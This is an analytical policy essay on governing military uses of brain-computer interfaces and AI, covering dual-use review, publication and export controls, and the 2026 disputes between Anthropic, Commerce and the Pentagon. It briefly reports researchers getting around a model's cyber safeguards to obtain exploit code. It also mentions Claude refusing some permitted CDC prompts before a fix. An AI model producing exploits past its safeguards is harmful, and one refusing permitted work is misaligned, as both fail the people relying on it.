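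The opinion recommended that the project evaluate its own research, make sure others used its data responsibly and consider conditions for working with institutions that take military money. It also called for the EU to set up an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with potential uses in the four areas. The project's leaders approved the opinion and created a working group drawn from every scientific division. The group's tasks included evaluating the project's research, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*. The ethics team also ran workshops, built around science-fiction-like scenarios, for researchers whose work seemed more likely to raise concerns (*Ethics and Society in Brain Research*, 2023).

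One such assessment covered neurorobotics, in which the project's engineers connected computer models of the brain to real and simulated robots, hoping to build machines that moved and perceived their surroundings more as animals do. In *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues (2020) brought ethicists and roboticists together to examine the work. They noted that mobile robots could have military uses and that others might misuse the project's software, which anyone could adapt. They concluded that at such an early stage "immediate intervention is not necessarily warranted" and recommended continuing to think about the ethics as the technology developed.

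They may well have been right, since the robots were far from ready for a battlefield. But some of the assessors were judging their own field, and waiting is riskier when the tools are public. If an army adapts the software in ten years, the project will be unable to withdraw it. Research Professional News reported the ethics team's view that open science makes it hard to manage how others apply brain research.

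The civilian-only rule probably did constrain research, because a proposal like DARPA's N3, openly intended for troops, would not have qualified for the money. What the opinion added is less clear. Ulnicane, who co-chaired the working group, wrote about the work soon after it began and mentioned no project that had been stopped or redesigned as a result. Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2022), in *Experimentation, learning and dialogue*, later acknowledged that efforts to make research more responsible still tend to focus on legal compliance at the expense of broader questions. The project has ended, but its ethics team produced an online tool, *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, to help other researchers spot worrying uses.

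### When each method would have flagged Scheuermann's flight

None of these methods governed Scheuermann's study, so the table shows what would probably have happened if they had.

| Method | Who decides | What follows from a bad finding | When it would have raised a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennison and Moreno | Scientists, with help from advisory bodies | Advice or a public warning | During planning, if the researchers thought about military uses |
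| Royal Society | Governments | Recommendations | In 2012, but only about interfaces in general |
| Casebeer and Giordano | Not settled | Steps to reduce the risk | When the simulator replaced the arm |
| Ienca and colleagues | Regulators, alongside professional guidelines | Whatever the regulation allows | Before the implant, if the regulation covered it |
| EU civilian-only rule | European Commission | Enforcement of the grant agreement | When the F-35 entered the research plan |
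| Human Brain Project opinion | The project's leaders | Changes to the research, or conditions on partners and data | During planning |
| Weapons conventions and US research-of-concern policy | States, funders and research institutions | Prohibition or extra safeguards | Never |

If someone had flagged the research during planning, the researchers could still have changed everything, but there would have been little to object to. Moreno had already warned in 2004 that signals for an artificial arm could also steer an aircraft. On that basis alone, a cautious reviewer might have blocked an arm that let a paralyzed woman feed herself. Ulnicane cites this trade-off between acting early and knowing enough, called the Collingridge dilemma, as do Tennison and colleagues.

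Much of this dilemma had gone by the time researchers switched the implant from controlling a robotic arm to controlling a fighter simulator. They knew that the implant worked, and they had a specific military use to assess. Connecting a simulator also takes deliberate effort, so a funder could easily make it a trigger for review. A grant could require a new assessment whenever researchers connect an implant to a different kind of machine, recruit a different kind of user or take on a military partner. The National Research Council gave similar advice in 2014, recommending that projects be rechecked as they progress, but it did not tie the rechecks to such events.

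A review at that point could have let the flight go ahead while making sure that Scheuermann, who had volunteered for research on a robotic arm, understood and accepted the new purpose. It could also have asked DARPA what a fighter jet would teach it that a wheelchair or a civilian plane would not. If DARPA had chosen the jet to impress an audience, the reviewers might have suggested using a wheelchair instead.

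The EU rule would have been the easiest of these methods to enforce and to get around, because the researchers could have used a simulated civilian plane and learned almost the same things about steering by thought. An air force could then have used the published results to build the military version itself.

### Is there a line between healing and war?

All of these methods assume that an assessor can tell a good use from a bad one. The political scientist Alison Howell challenged this in *Neuroscience and War* (2017), arguing that the idea of dual use assumes a clear line between healing and war. Armies treat people partly so that they can fight again. If a brain stimulator relieves a drone pilot's depression and the pilot returns to carrying out strikes, the treatment has helped both the patient and the war effort, and an assessor who classifies it only as medical overlooks its military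 effect.

The Royal Society's group conceded that terms such as "responsible" and "dual use" often contain hidden judgments about which countries and causes deserve support, but it did not pursue the question because its instructions did not cover it. The Human Brain Project's ethics team also found that the boundary between civilian and military work was blurred in practice, since the same research can have both civilian and military funders, and an army can put it to civilian uses.

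Mahfoud and colleagues proposed looking for particular harmful uses instead of classifying whole technologies. An assessor can then object to using brain stimulation on a prisoner during an interrogation without deciding where medicine ends and war begins. That use is wrong whether the device came from a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Tennison and Moreno's warning about secrecy also supports a practical reason for scientists not to refuse all military work just because no part of it is purely medical. If they did, they could lose their chance to see and criticize what the military was doing.

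These replies work well for extreme cases but less well for the drone pilot. Whether returning the pilot to duty is harmful depends on whether the strikes are justified, and a neuroethics committee has no special knowledge of that. Assessment is still worthwhile despite Howell's objection, but the objection shows why a committee should not stop once it finds that a program has a medical purpose. For a military treatment program, the committee could at least ask whether patients may decline to return to the work that made them ill.

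### What UNIDIR and UNESCO ask of states

International bodies have mostly discussed neurotechnology as a matter of human rights and ethics. Mantellassi and Madziwa found little discussion of it in disarmament forums beyond a brief mention in a 2024 UN Security Council briefing and some attention to neuroscience under the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

The first recommendation is for states to extend existing talks. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons, for example, should consider what human control means when an operator is connected to the weapon through a brain interface. If a computer feeds suggestions directly into the operator's brain, the operator may be unable to tell those suggestions from their own thoughts. Members of the biological and chemical weapons conventions should stay ready for new ways of affecting the brain, and states should consider whether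 some devices need export controls. Cybersecurity negotiators may also need to consider attacks on implants, since researchers have shown that false signals could cause unwanted movements.

They think it is too early for a separate process on military neurotechnology, though one might become necessary. They first want research into which devices would be most valuable to armies and which risks are most likely. This is sensible because many of the weapons are speculative. But an official who must decide about a particular project this year would have a list of risks and no threshold for refusing it.

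UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, went further on civilian uses in November 2025, when its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, require explicit consent and keep the technology affordable. It advises against non-medical use on children and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. If governments followed it, a company could not easily make office workers wear headsets that track their attention.

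An army that wanted to do the same to its soldiers would face much less pressure. The Recommendation is not binding, and its best-known safeguards concern patients, children and employees. Mantellassi and Madziwa suggest that the norms now developing for civilian neurotechnology may need equivalents for war. The United States, the country that matters most for DARPA's research, also announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

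Earlier guidance has the same weakness. *Neuroethics guidance documents* (O'Shaughnessy, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 sets of recommendations from governments, academic groups and professional bodies. Those for developers often advised against "sensitive" or "malign" applications, such as manipulative marketing or military use. Advice for broader audiences tended to be less specific. Cabrera and colleagues found only one US policy document devoted to military brain-computer interfaces, the RAND Corporation's 2020 report, and it was purely advisory.

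### When the technology has no single purpose

General-purpose AI makes project-by-project judgment much harder. Scheuermann's researchers had to connect a simulator to her implant, which gave a reviewer a specific change to look for. A company trains a language model for thousands of uses, and a customer can switch it from summarizing medical records to suggesting targets by typing a different request. A reviewer who examined the training project would find many civilian and military uses and little reason to single one out. Capability tests can show whether a model could help with a dangerous task, but not which customers will use it for one. The military's own projects are easier to judge, since an army that wants a model to help choose targets has to connect it to intelligence data and decide who acts on its answers. A reviewer could assess that system much as Casebeer and Giordano would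 assess the F-35, but would need access to the military's plans, which the company that trained the model may not have.

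## Controlling publication, secrecy and exports

Outsiders can assess a military project only if they know about it. DARPA officials have pointed to the openness of their brain research as proof of good intentions, while the Commerce Department has worried that American brain technology could help foreign armies. Publication rules, classification and export controls let officials decide who learns about a technology or obtains it, but they do much less to govern how the US military uses it.

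### Can a program that publishes everything hide a weapon?

Geoffrey Ling defended his prosthetics program to Defense One by pointing out that it published its work. He asked why anyone building an autonomous weapon would publish it "for our adversaries to read." He added that publication meant the program had served the whole world as well as America.

Publishing the methods behind a brain-controlled arm is decent evidence that the agency does not think of the device as a weapon, since armies usually gain from keeping weapons secret. But a separate secret project can use the published research without the original researchers knowing, because engineers with security clearances can read journal articles too.

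Publication also helps people who would misuse the research, and authors cannot take back what they have published. Ling's openness reduced the chance of a secret American weapon but slightly raised the chance of a foreign one.

In its early years, DARPA ran a classified program of mind-control experiments called Project Pandora, according to Defense One. The magazine's writer therefore asked Justin Sanchez, then head of DARPA's Biological Technologies Office, whether any of the agency's neurotechnology work was classified. Sanchez said he couldn't answer "one way or another." Asked about his own work, he said, "I'm not doing any classified work on the neurotechnology end."

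An official barred from discussing classified work would have to give the first answer whether or not a secret program existed, so it isn't evidence of one. The second answer is somewhat reassuring because Sanchez oversaw most of this research, but it doesn't cover DARPA's other offices, the armed services or the intelligence agencies.

### What researchers may publish

The basic rule comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985. The government is supposed to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, officials should classify the work, which forces them to follow the formal rules on secrecy. President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred them from classifying basic research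 with no clear connection to national security, or anything else to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

In a 2010 memo, Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, applied the directive to research contracts. The Department would not restrict the publication of unclassified basic research, or of applied research conducted on a university campus. Carter allowed rare exceptions, such as for applied work likely to reveal how well a military system performed, but officials had to write them into the contract.

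DARPA decides whether the work under an award counts as fundamental research. If not, the team needs DARPA's permission before releasing results. A single project can include both kinds of work. In the hypothetical helmet project described earlier, the university could publish its method of reading brain signals through the skull, while the company building the helmet might have to ask DARPA before reporting how well a soldier flew drones with it. Readers of the university's article wouldn't learn how close the method was to military use.

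Codon reports that people with DARPA funding must also ask permission before speaking to writers and journalists. A scientist may therefore be free to publish a paper but still need approval to explain it to a reporter. This weakens openness as a safeguard, because a reporter would ask what the sponsor hopes to do with the result, which papers seldom mention.

### Where N3's public record stops

Freedom to publish also doesn't guarantee a public account of how a program turned out. DARPA named six teams for N3, its wearable brain interface program, in 2019, and most later news about the program came from those teams. Rice University announced in January 2021 that DARPA had given its researchers $8 million in follow-up funding for a demonstration in animals, and said human tests might begin as early as 2022. In 2022, the Rice group and its partners published an experiment in which a magnetic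 field activated chosen neurons in genetically modified fruit flies, causing the flies to spread their wings in about half a second.

Making a fly move its wings is far from enabling a soldier to control a drone swarm. Codon still listed N3 as ongoing in 2023, but its account doesn't cover which teams reached tests in human volunteers, whether any met DARPA's targets, or whether an armed service took over a device.

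The silence about N3 could follow a technical failure, a transfer to a classified program or ordinary neglect, and outsiders can't tell which. Codon found that DARPA does not update its project pages or willingly disclose what its grants achieved, even for projects that were never secret. The agency said it was too busy.

DARPA has reported on its programs more candidly in the past. In her closing report on the biocybernetics program, Judith Daly was frank about what the program had failed to achieve. Outsiders would learn more from a few pages like that on N3 than from another dozen papers on its components.

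### Export controls on brain-computer interfaces

A company may need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export controlled items with both civilian and military uses. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS extend these controls to emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Officials must first consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would slow the technology's spread.

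BIS named brain-computer interfaces as a candidate for export controls in November 2018 and received about 13 comments on them. In October 2021 it asked the public for more comments in the Federal Register (2021). It asked whether the technology could give the United States or an adversary "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage," and mentioned possible uses in soldiers' decision-making and in crewed and uncrewed operations. Its 12 questions also covered hacking, ethics, and whether controls on software would damage American leadership more or less than controls on hardware.

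Most of the earlier commenters had warned against broad controls. They argued that licensing could hinder research on aids for disabled people and drive developers to countries without similar rules. One cited the harm that tighter controls had done to the American satellite industry. Another pointed out that the technology was already available in other countries, so a purely American control would mostly hurt American sellers. Several wanted the United States to agree on any controls with its allies.

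BIS made little progress after that. It was still reviewing the question in September 2022, according to GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a short briefing by Congress's audit agency. Winston & Strawn's *BIS to Host Brain Computer Interface Conference Feb 16 and 17 2023* (2023) reports that BIS had received few comments and called a conference to understand the technology better. At the conference, BIS officials said the interfaces might eventually give foreign governments a military advantage, and advocates answered that restrictions would slow work on diseases such as ALS (Export Compliance Daily, *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls*, 2023). Karen Rommelfanger, who had advised DARPA on ethics, said people don't need an ethicist when things are "clearly black and white."

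BIS was still deciding whether to regulate the interfaces when it published its conference notice in the Federal Register (2023), more than four years after it first named them. Its 2021 request had imposed no restrictions, so a company could still sell a headset abroad under existing rules.

Commerce did restrict some of the likely buyers. In December 2021, the month comments closed, it placed China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American exporters may not freely supply. It accused them of using biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry," but did not publish evidence that such a weapon existed.

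After the listing, an exporter needed a license to send these institutes any item covered by the export regulations, even ordinary laboratory equipment. The listing did not restrict brain-computer interfaces in general, so a Chinese company that was not on the list could still buy a brain-computer headset without a license unless another rule required one. The institutes' scientists could also still read American journals, because the regulations exempt published research. Export controls are therefore poorly suited to a program like Ling's, which had already published its methods.

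### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce used section 1758 again, this time against the AI company Anthropic, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of organizations for cyber defense.

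On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

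Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it now needs a license, without a public rulemaking. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 1758 allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a separate regulation allows BIS to require a license if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce could apply the controls to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a French engineer in Boston counts as exporting it to France.

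Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

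The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, likened the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it also reported that researchers at Commerce's own AI testing center had judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

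Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations using Mythos 5, having decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos 5 was still available only to approved users. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

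The order fully constrained Anthropic. Commerce barred the use of two finished products for almost three weeks, and Anthropic changed a safeguard it had considered adequate. The company had objected to the order, so it would very probably have kept the models online otherwise.

### Was it an export?

Critics first attacked the legal theory. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought BIS lacked that power.

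The government could reply in two ways. The first is that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory could question a model millions of times and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers the second reply, that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. That would better justify blocking dangerous answers than cutting off people with harmless requests, such as a Canadian lawyer who wanted help with a contract.

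The order's scope was also hard to reconcile with its stated reason. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but Lutnick cut off foreign nationals from every country, including allies. The order even covered Anthropic employees who might have helped repair the safeguards.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and whether Commerce had followed the notice process in section 1758. BIS had followed that process for brain-computer interfaces for years without restricting anything, but it restricted Fable 5 without first giving Congress its reasons.

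R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that Commerce had published no criteria and had singled out a company the administration already disliked. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Without published criteria, Commerce had no easy way to show that Lutnick had acted in good faith, although these events don't prove that he acted in bad faith.

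The order may also have helped foreign competitors. The next day, according to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run, and advertised it as free of borders. One release doesn't show how many customers switched, but commenters had warned BIS about the same danger with brain-computer interfaces.

The best argument for what Commerce did is the need for speed. If a model could help attackers break into power grids, a six-week public comment period would be far too long. Anthropic itself agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it did so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Commerce could have acted immediately and still published its reasons and criteria within days, with any dangerous details removed.

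No court decided who was right. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Data centers now need a license for such chips if they use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

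### AI on classified networks

Export controls keep a model away from foreigners. The American military's use of AI is partly hidden from the public because it takes place on classified networks.

Companies announce that their models are available in classified settings. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon said that Claude models would run in a Palantir system approved for information up to the Secret level. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said that agencies were already using them in classified settings. These announcements confirm that a model is in use and suggest what it might do, such as analyzing intelligence reports. They don't show which units use it, how often it makes mistakes or whether its answers have affected a decision to attack.

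A few people outside the executive branch can find out more. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, though their staff do, and the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees can demand classified briefings. The House members who wrote to Lutnick suggested a classified roundtable for this reason. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can limit notification to the leaders of a few committees. GAO auditors with clearances can examine secret defense programs, but GAO has often had trouble getting information from intelligence agencies. A judge may see classified evidence if a case reaches court, but secret systems rarely lead to lawsuits because few people know about them.

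The company that made the model may see less than any of them, because its engineers need clearances to work on the network and the customer may keep the prompts and answers to itself. DARPA's critics could at least read the papers from Ling's program and argue about where the work might lead, but scientists outside the government have no similar record of how a language model performs on a classified network.

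## Limiting military use by contract

A company that cannot see how the military uses its model can still write limits into the contract. Anthropic did this, refused to remove two of the limits in February 2026, and within days lost its place as a military supplier. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted legally.

By contrast, the DARPA calls for proposals described earlier set conditions on the brain research itself. Teams had to get approval before experimenting on people, for example, and the faster-learning program allowed only noninvasive stimulation. The calls did not reserve a device for medicine or forbid the armed forces to adapt it later. The European Union's civilian-only rule comes closer to limiting military use, but it covers the funded research and not what an army does with the published results.

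An individual DARPA award could contain a stricter term, but a university has little power to demand one because it is asking for the money. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the government also normally gets a free license to use inventions made with its research funds. A surgeon who developed an implant with DARPA's money could not use the patent to stop the military from building a weapon, though the surgeon could refuse to work on it.

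Such a term would have had some value. If the award behind Jan Scheuermann's robotic arm had limited her implant to restoring lost abilities, DARPA would have had to renegotiate before the F-35 flight. An AI company can ask for more because it owns a finished product developed with private money.

### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

By July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These were "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, which are exempt from much of the standard procurement regulation, so the two sides can negotiate terms that are fixed in ordinary contracts. A successful prototype can also lead to a larger production deal without a new competition.

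Anthropic's two-year agreement was meant to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the Department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department was paying to fit existing models to military work.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department got Claude Gov, the national security version, through partner companies' platforms. Those companies had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models.

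By January 2026 the policy for these partners was much looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." The Department's security agency knew of no problem with this policy. While the limits were in force, the agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

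### Limits that Anthropic could not enforce

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The California court found that the company could not see the Department's prompts or change a model once the Department had installed it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the system could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to build files on 10,000 protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist, if at all. It could then have sued or ended the agreement.

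Claude's training also limits its use, separately from the contract. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making biological weapons, and to follow a written constitution of general principles. A model might therefore refuse a task that the contract allows. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

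The difference between a promise and a trained refusal became important in the lawsuits because the Department could still break a promised rule and argue about it later, while a trained refusal could stop an officer in the middle of a task.

### How the negotiations failed

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the Department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

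On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The order appears under a heading that includes the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism."

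Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei also made his argument publicly, in a long essay in January and a newspaper interview in February. On February 24 he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the Department.

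Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods the nation needs. Invoking the act would mean treating Anthropic as essential, which is hard to reconcile with designating it too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even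 for tasks unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

The formal designation came on March 3, and the Department's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Department systems within 180 days. But Michael was still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

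### Who should decide what is off limits?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut off funding for an operation, but neither has comparable power over Anthropic's board. If the company can forbid a military use that the law allows, unelected people are making part of the nation's defense policy. Missile makers do not approve targets, and Hegseth saw no reason to treat a software maker differently.

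Contractual limits are also hard to apply, especially in combat. An officer defending a base against a swarm of drones cannot stop to work out whether the company's lawyers would call the response autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If four suppliers each had their own limits, the officer might also have to remember which rules applied to which model. Even with time to think, it is unclear, for instance, whether checking the travel records of 5,000 service members for signs of spying would count as mass surveillance.

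Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The Department had experienced some of this uncertainty during an overseas operation, when an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about the use of Claude and Michael took the question as a challenge. Amodei later assured the Department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to interfere.

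Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions, but argued that "lawful" is too low a standard for a technology that lawmakers did not foresee. Amodei told Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans." For example, an agency might need a warrant to demand location records from a phone company, but it can buy similar records that data brokers sell openly. When analysts had to read such records themselves, the work limited how much surveillance was practical. A model could combine millions of records with social media posts and profile everyone who attended a rally, without any new law permitting it.

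Amodei based his argument about weapons on engineering. Anthropic's staff had trained and tested Claude and did not think it could reliably choose whom to kill. A manufacturer that knows its truck's brakes fail on steep hills may reasonably refuse to sell it for mountain roads, even if the sale is legal. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, which he would have had little reason to do if he were trying to control military operations.

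I think the limit on weapons is easier to defend than the limit on surveillance, because the developer knows more than the customer about how the model fails, and better models might make the limit unnecessary. The limit on surveillance depends more on a political judgment about privacy, which elected officials have a better claim to make, even if they have been slow to do so. But neither of the government's arguments means that Anthropic has to sell. Thayer himself wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business." If the Department finds a supplier's terms unacceptable, it can buy from another supplier, and it was already arranging to do so.

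### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It named three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two sound like the limits Hegseth had just rejected. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, from Built In, reports that critics asked why the Pentagon would accept limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic.

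OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract clause that lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law." The contract also prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," a condition that OpenAI's red line does not include.

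Suppose the Department approved an armed drone that could pick out and shoot people inside a marked area without asking an operator. If no law or policy required human control of that drone, OpenAI's clause would not apply to it, but Anthropic's policy would still have forbidden the use. OpenAI's clause therefore adds no limits on weapons beyond those in existing law and policy. Its main legal benefit is that breaking those limits would also breach the contract, which would give OpenAI a reason to complain or withdraw.

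The Department can also rewrite its own policy. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) asked in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* whether the agreement would hold the Department to the rules in force when it signed. The contract cites one directive by date, the January 2023 version of the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, in its requirement for testing before deployment. OpenAI could argue that a later, weaker directive would not relax that requirement. The condition about human control has no date, so it is most naturally read as following whatever policy is in force at the time.

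OpenAI's technical terms go beyond what any statute requires. The company said it would provide its models only through the cloud and would not install them on "edge devices," meaning hardware, such as a drone, that runs the model itself. A drone that lost its connection therefore could not keep using OpenAI's model to fight. The company also said it would run its own safety system, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses, which it could update.

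These measures have gaps. A model in a distant data center can still send a target's coordinates to a connected drone. And if a classifier blocked a request that the Department considered lawful, officials could cite the "all lawful purposes" clause and demand that OpenAI change the classifier.

| | Anthropic's policy for the Department | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
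| Surveillance of Americans | Prohibited if mass surveillance | Stated red line against mass domestic surveillance |
| Can the company monitor use? | No | Yes, through its own safety system |
| If the Department loosens its weapons policy | Limit stays the same | Limit on human control probably loosens too |

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. But Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered, while OpenAI runs and updates a live safety system between its model and the military user. If a supplier's ability to interfere were the main concern, OpenAI's arrangement would be the riskier one. The Department seems to have cared more about who had final authority over lawful uses.

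OpenAI considered its approach safer and criticized other AI companies for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Each company had identified a real weakness in the other's position. Anthropic could not enforce its strict rules, while OpenAI had some means of enforcement but a much weaker rule on weapons.

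Hegseth's January order applies to any contract through which the Department buys AI services, so it also covers Google and xAI. Either company would need an exception to keep a limit like Anthropic's. Both could still try to negotiate technical terms like OpenAI's, because a clause that permits every lawful use does not by itself require a company to put its model on a drone.

### Two laws and two courts

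Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, so the dispute went to two courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he signed two designation letters on the same day. One relied on section 3252 of Title 10, a narrow law on the Department's most sensitive information systems. Anthropic challenged that letter, along with the public orders from Trump and Hegseth, before a federal district judge in San Francisco. The other letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must bring challenges under that law directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

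The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. An American company that openly insists on its contract is hard to describe as an adversary, but the term "any person" includes it.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain law |
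|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, largely for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Department, 2–1 |
| Result | Designation and wider bans set aside | Exclusion upheld |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. To win that claim, the company first had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway.

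Lin found plenty of evidence on the first point. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The punishment came a day after Amodei publicly refused.

Government lawyers replied that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years and got into trouble only when it rejected a contract term. This is a reasonable point, but they undermined it in another filing, where they said the Department feared that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took this as an admission that signing would not have protected the company. She also noted that the limits had been in place for two years, during which officials had praised Claude.

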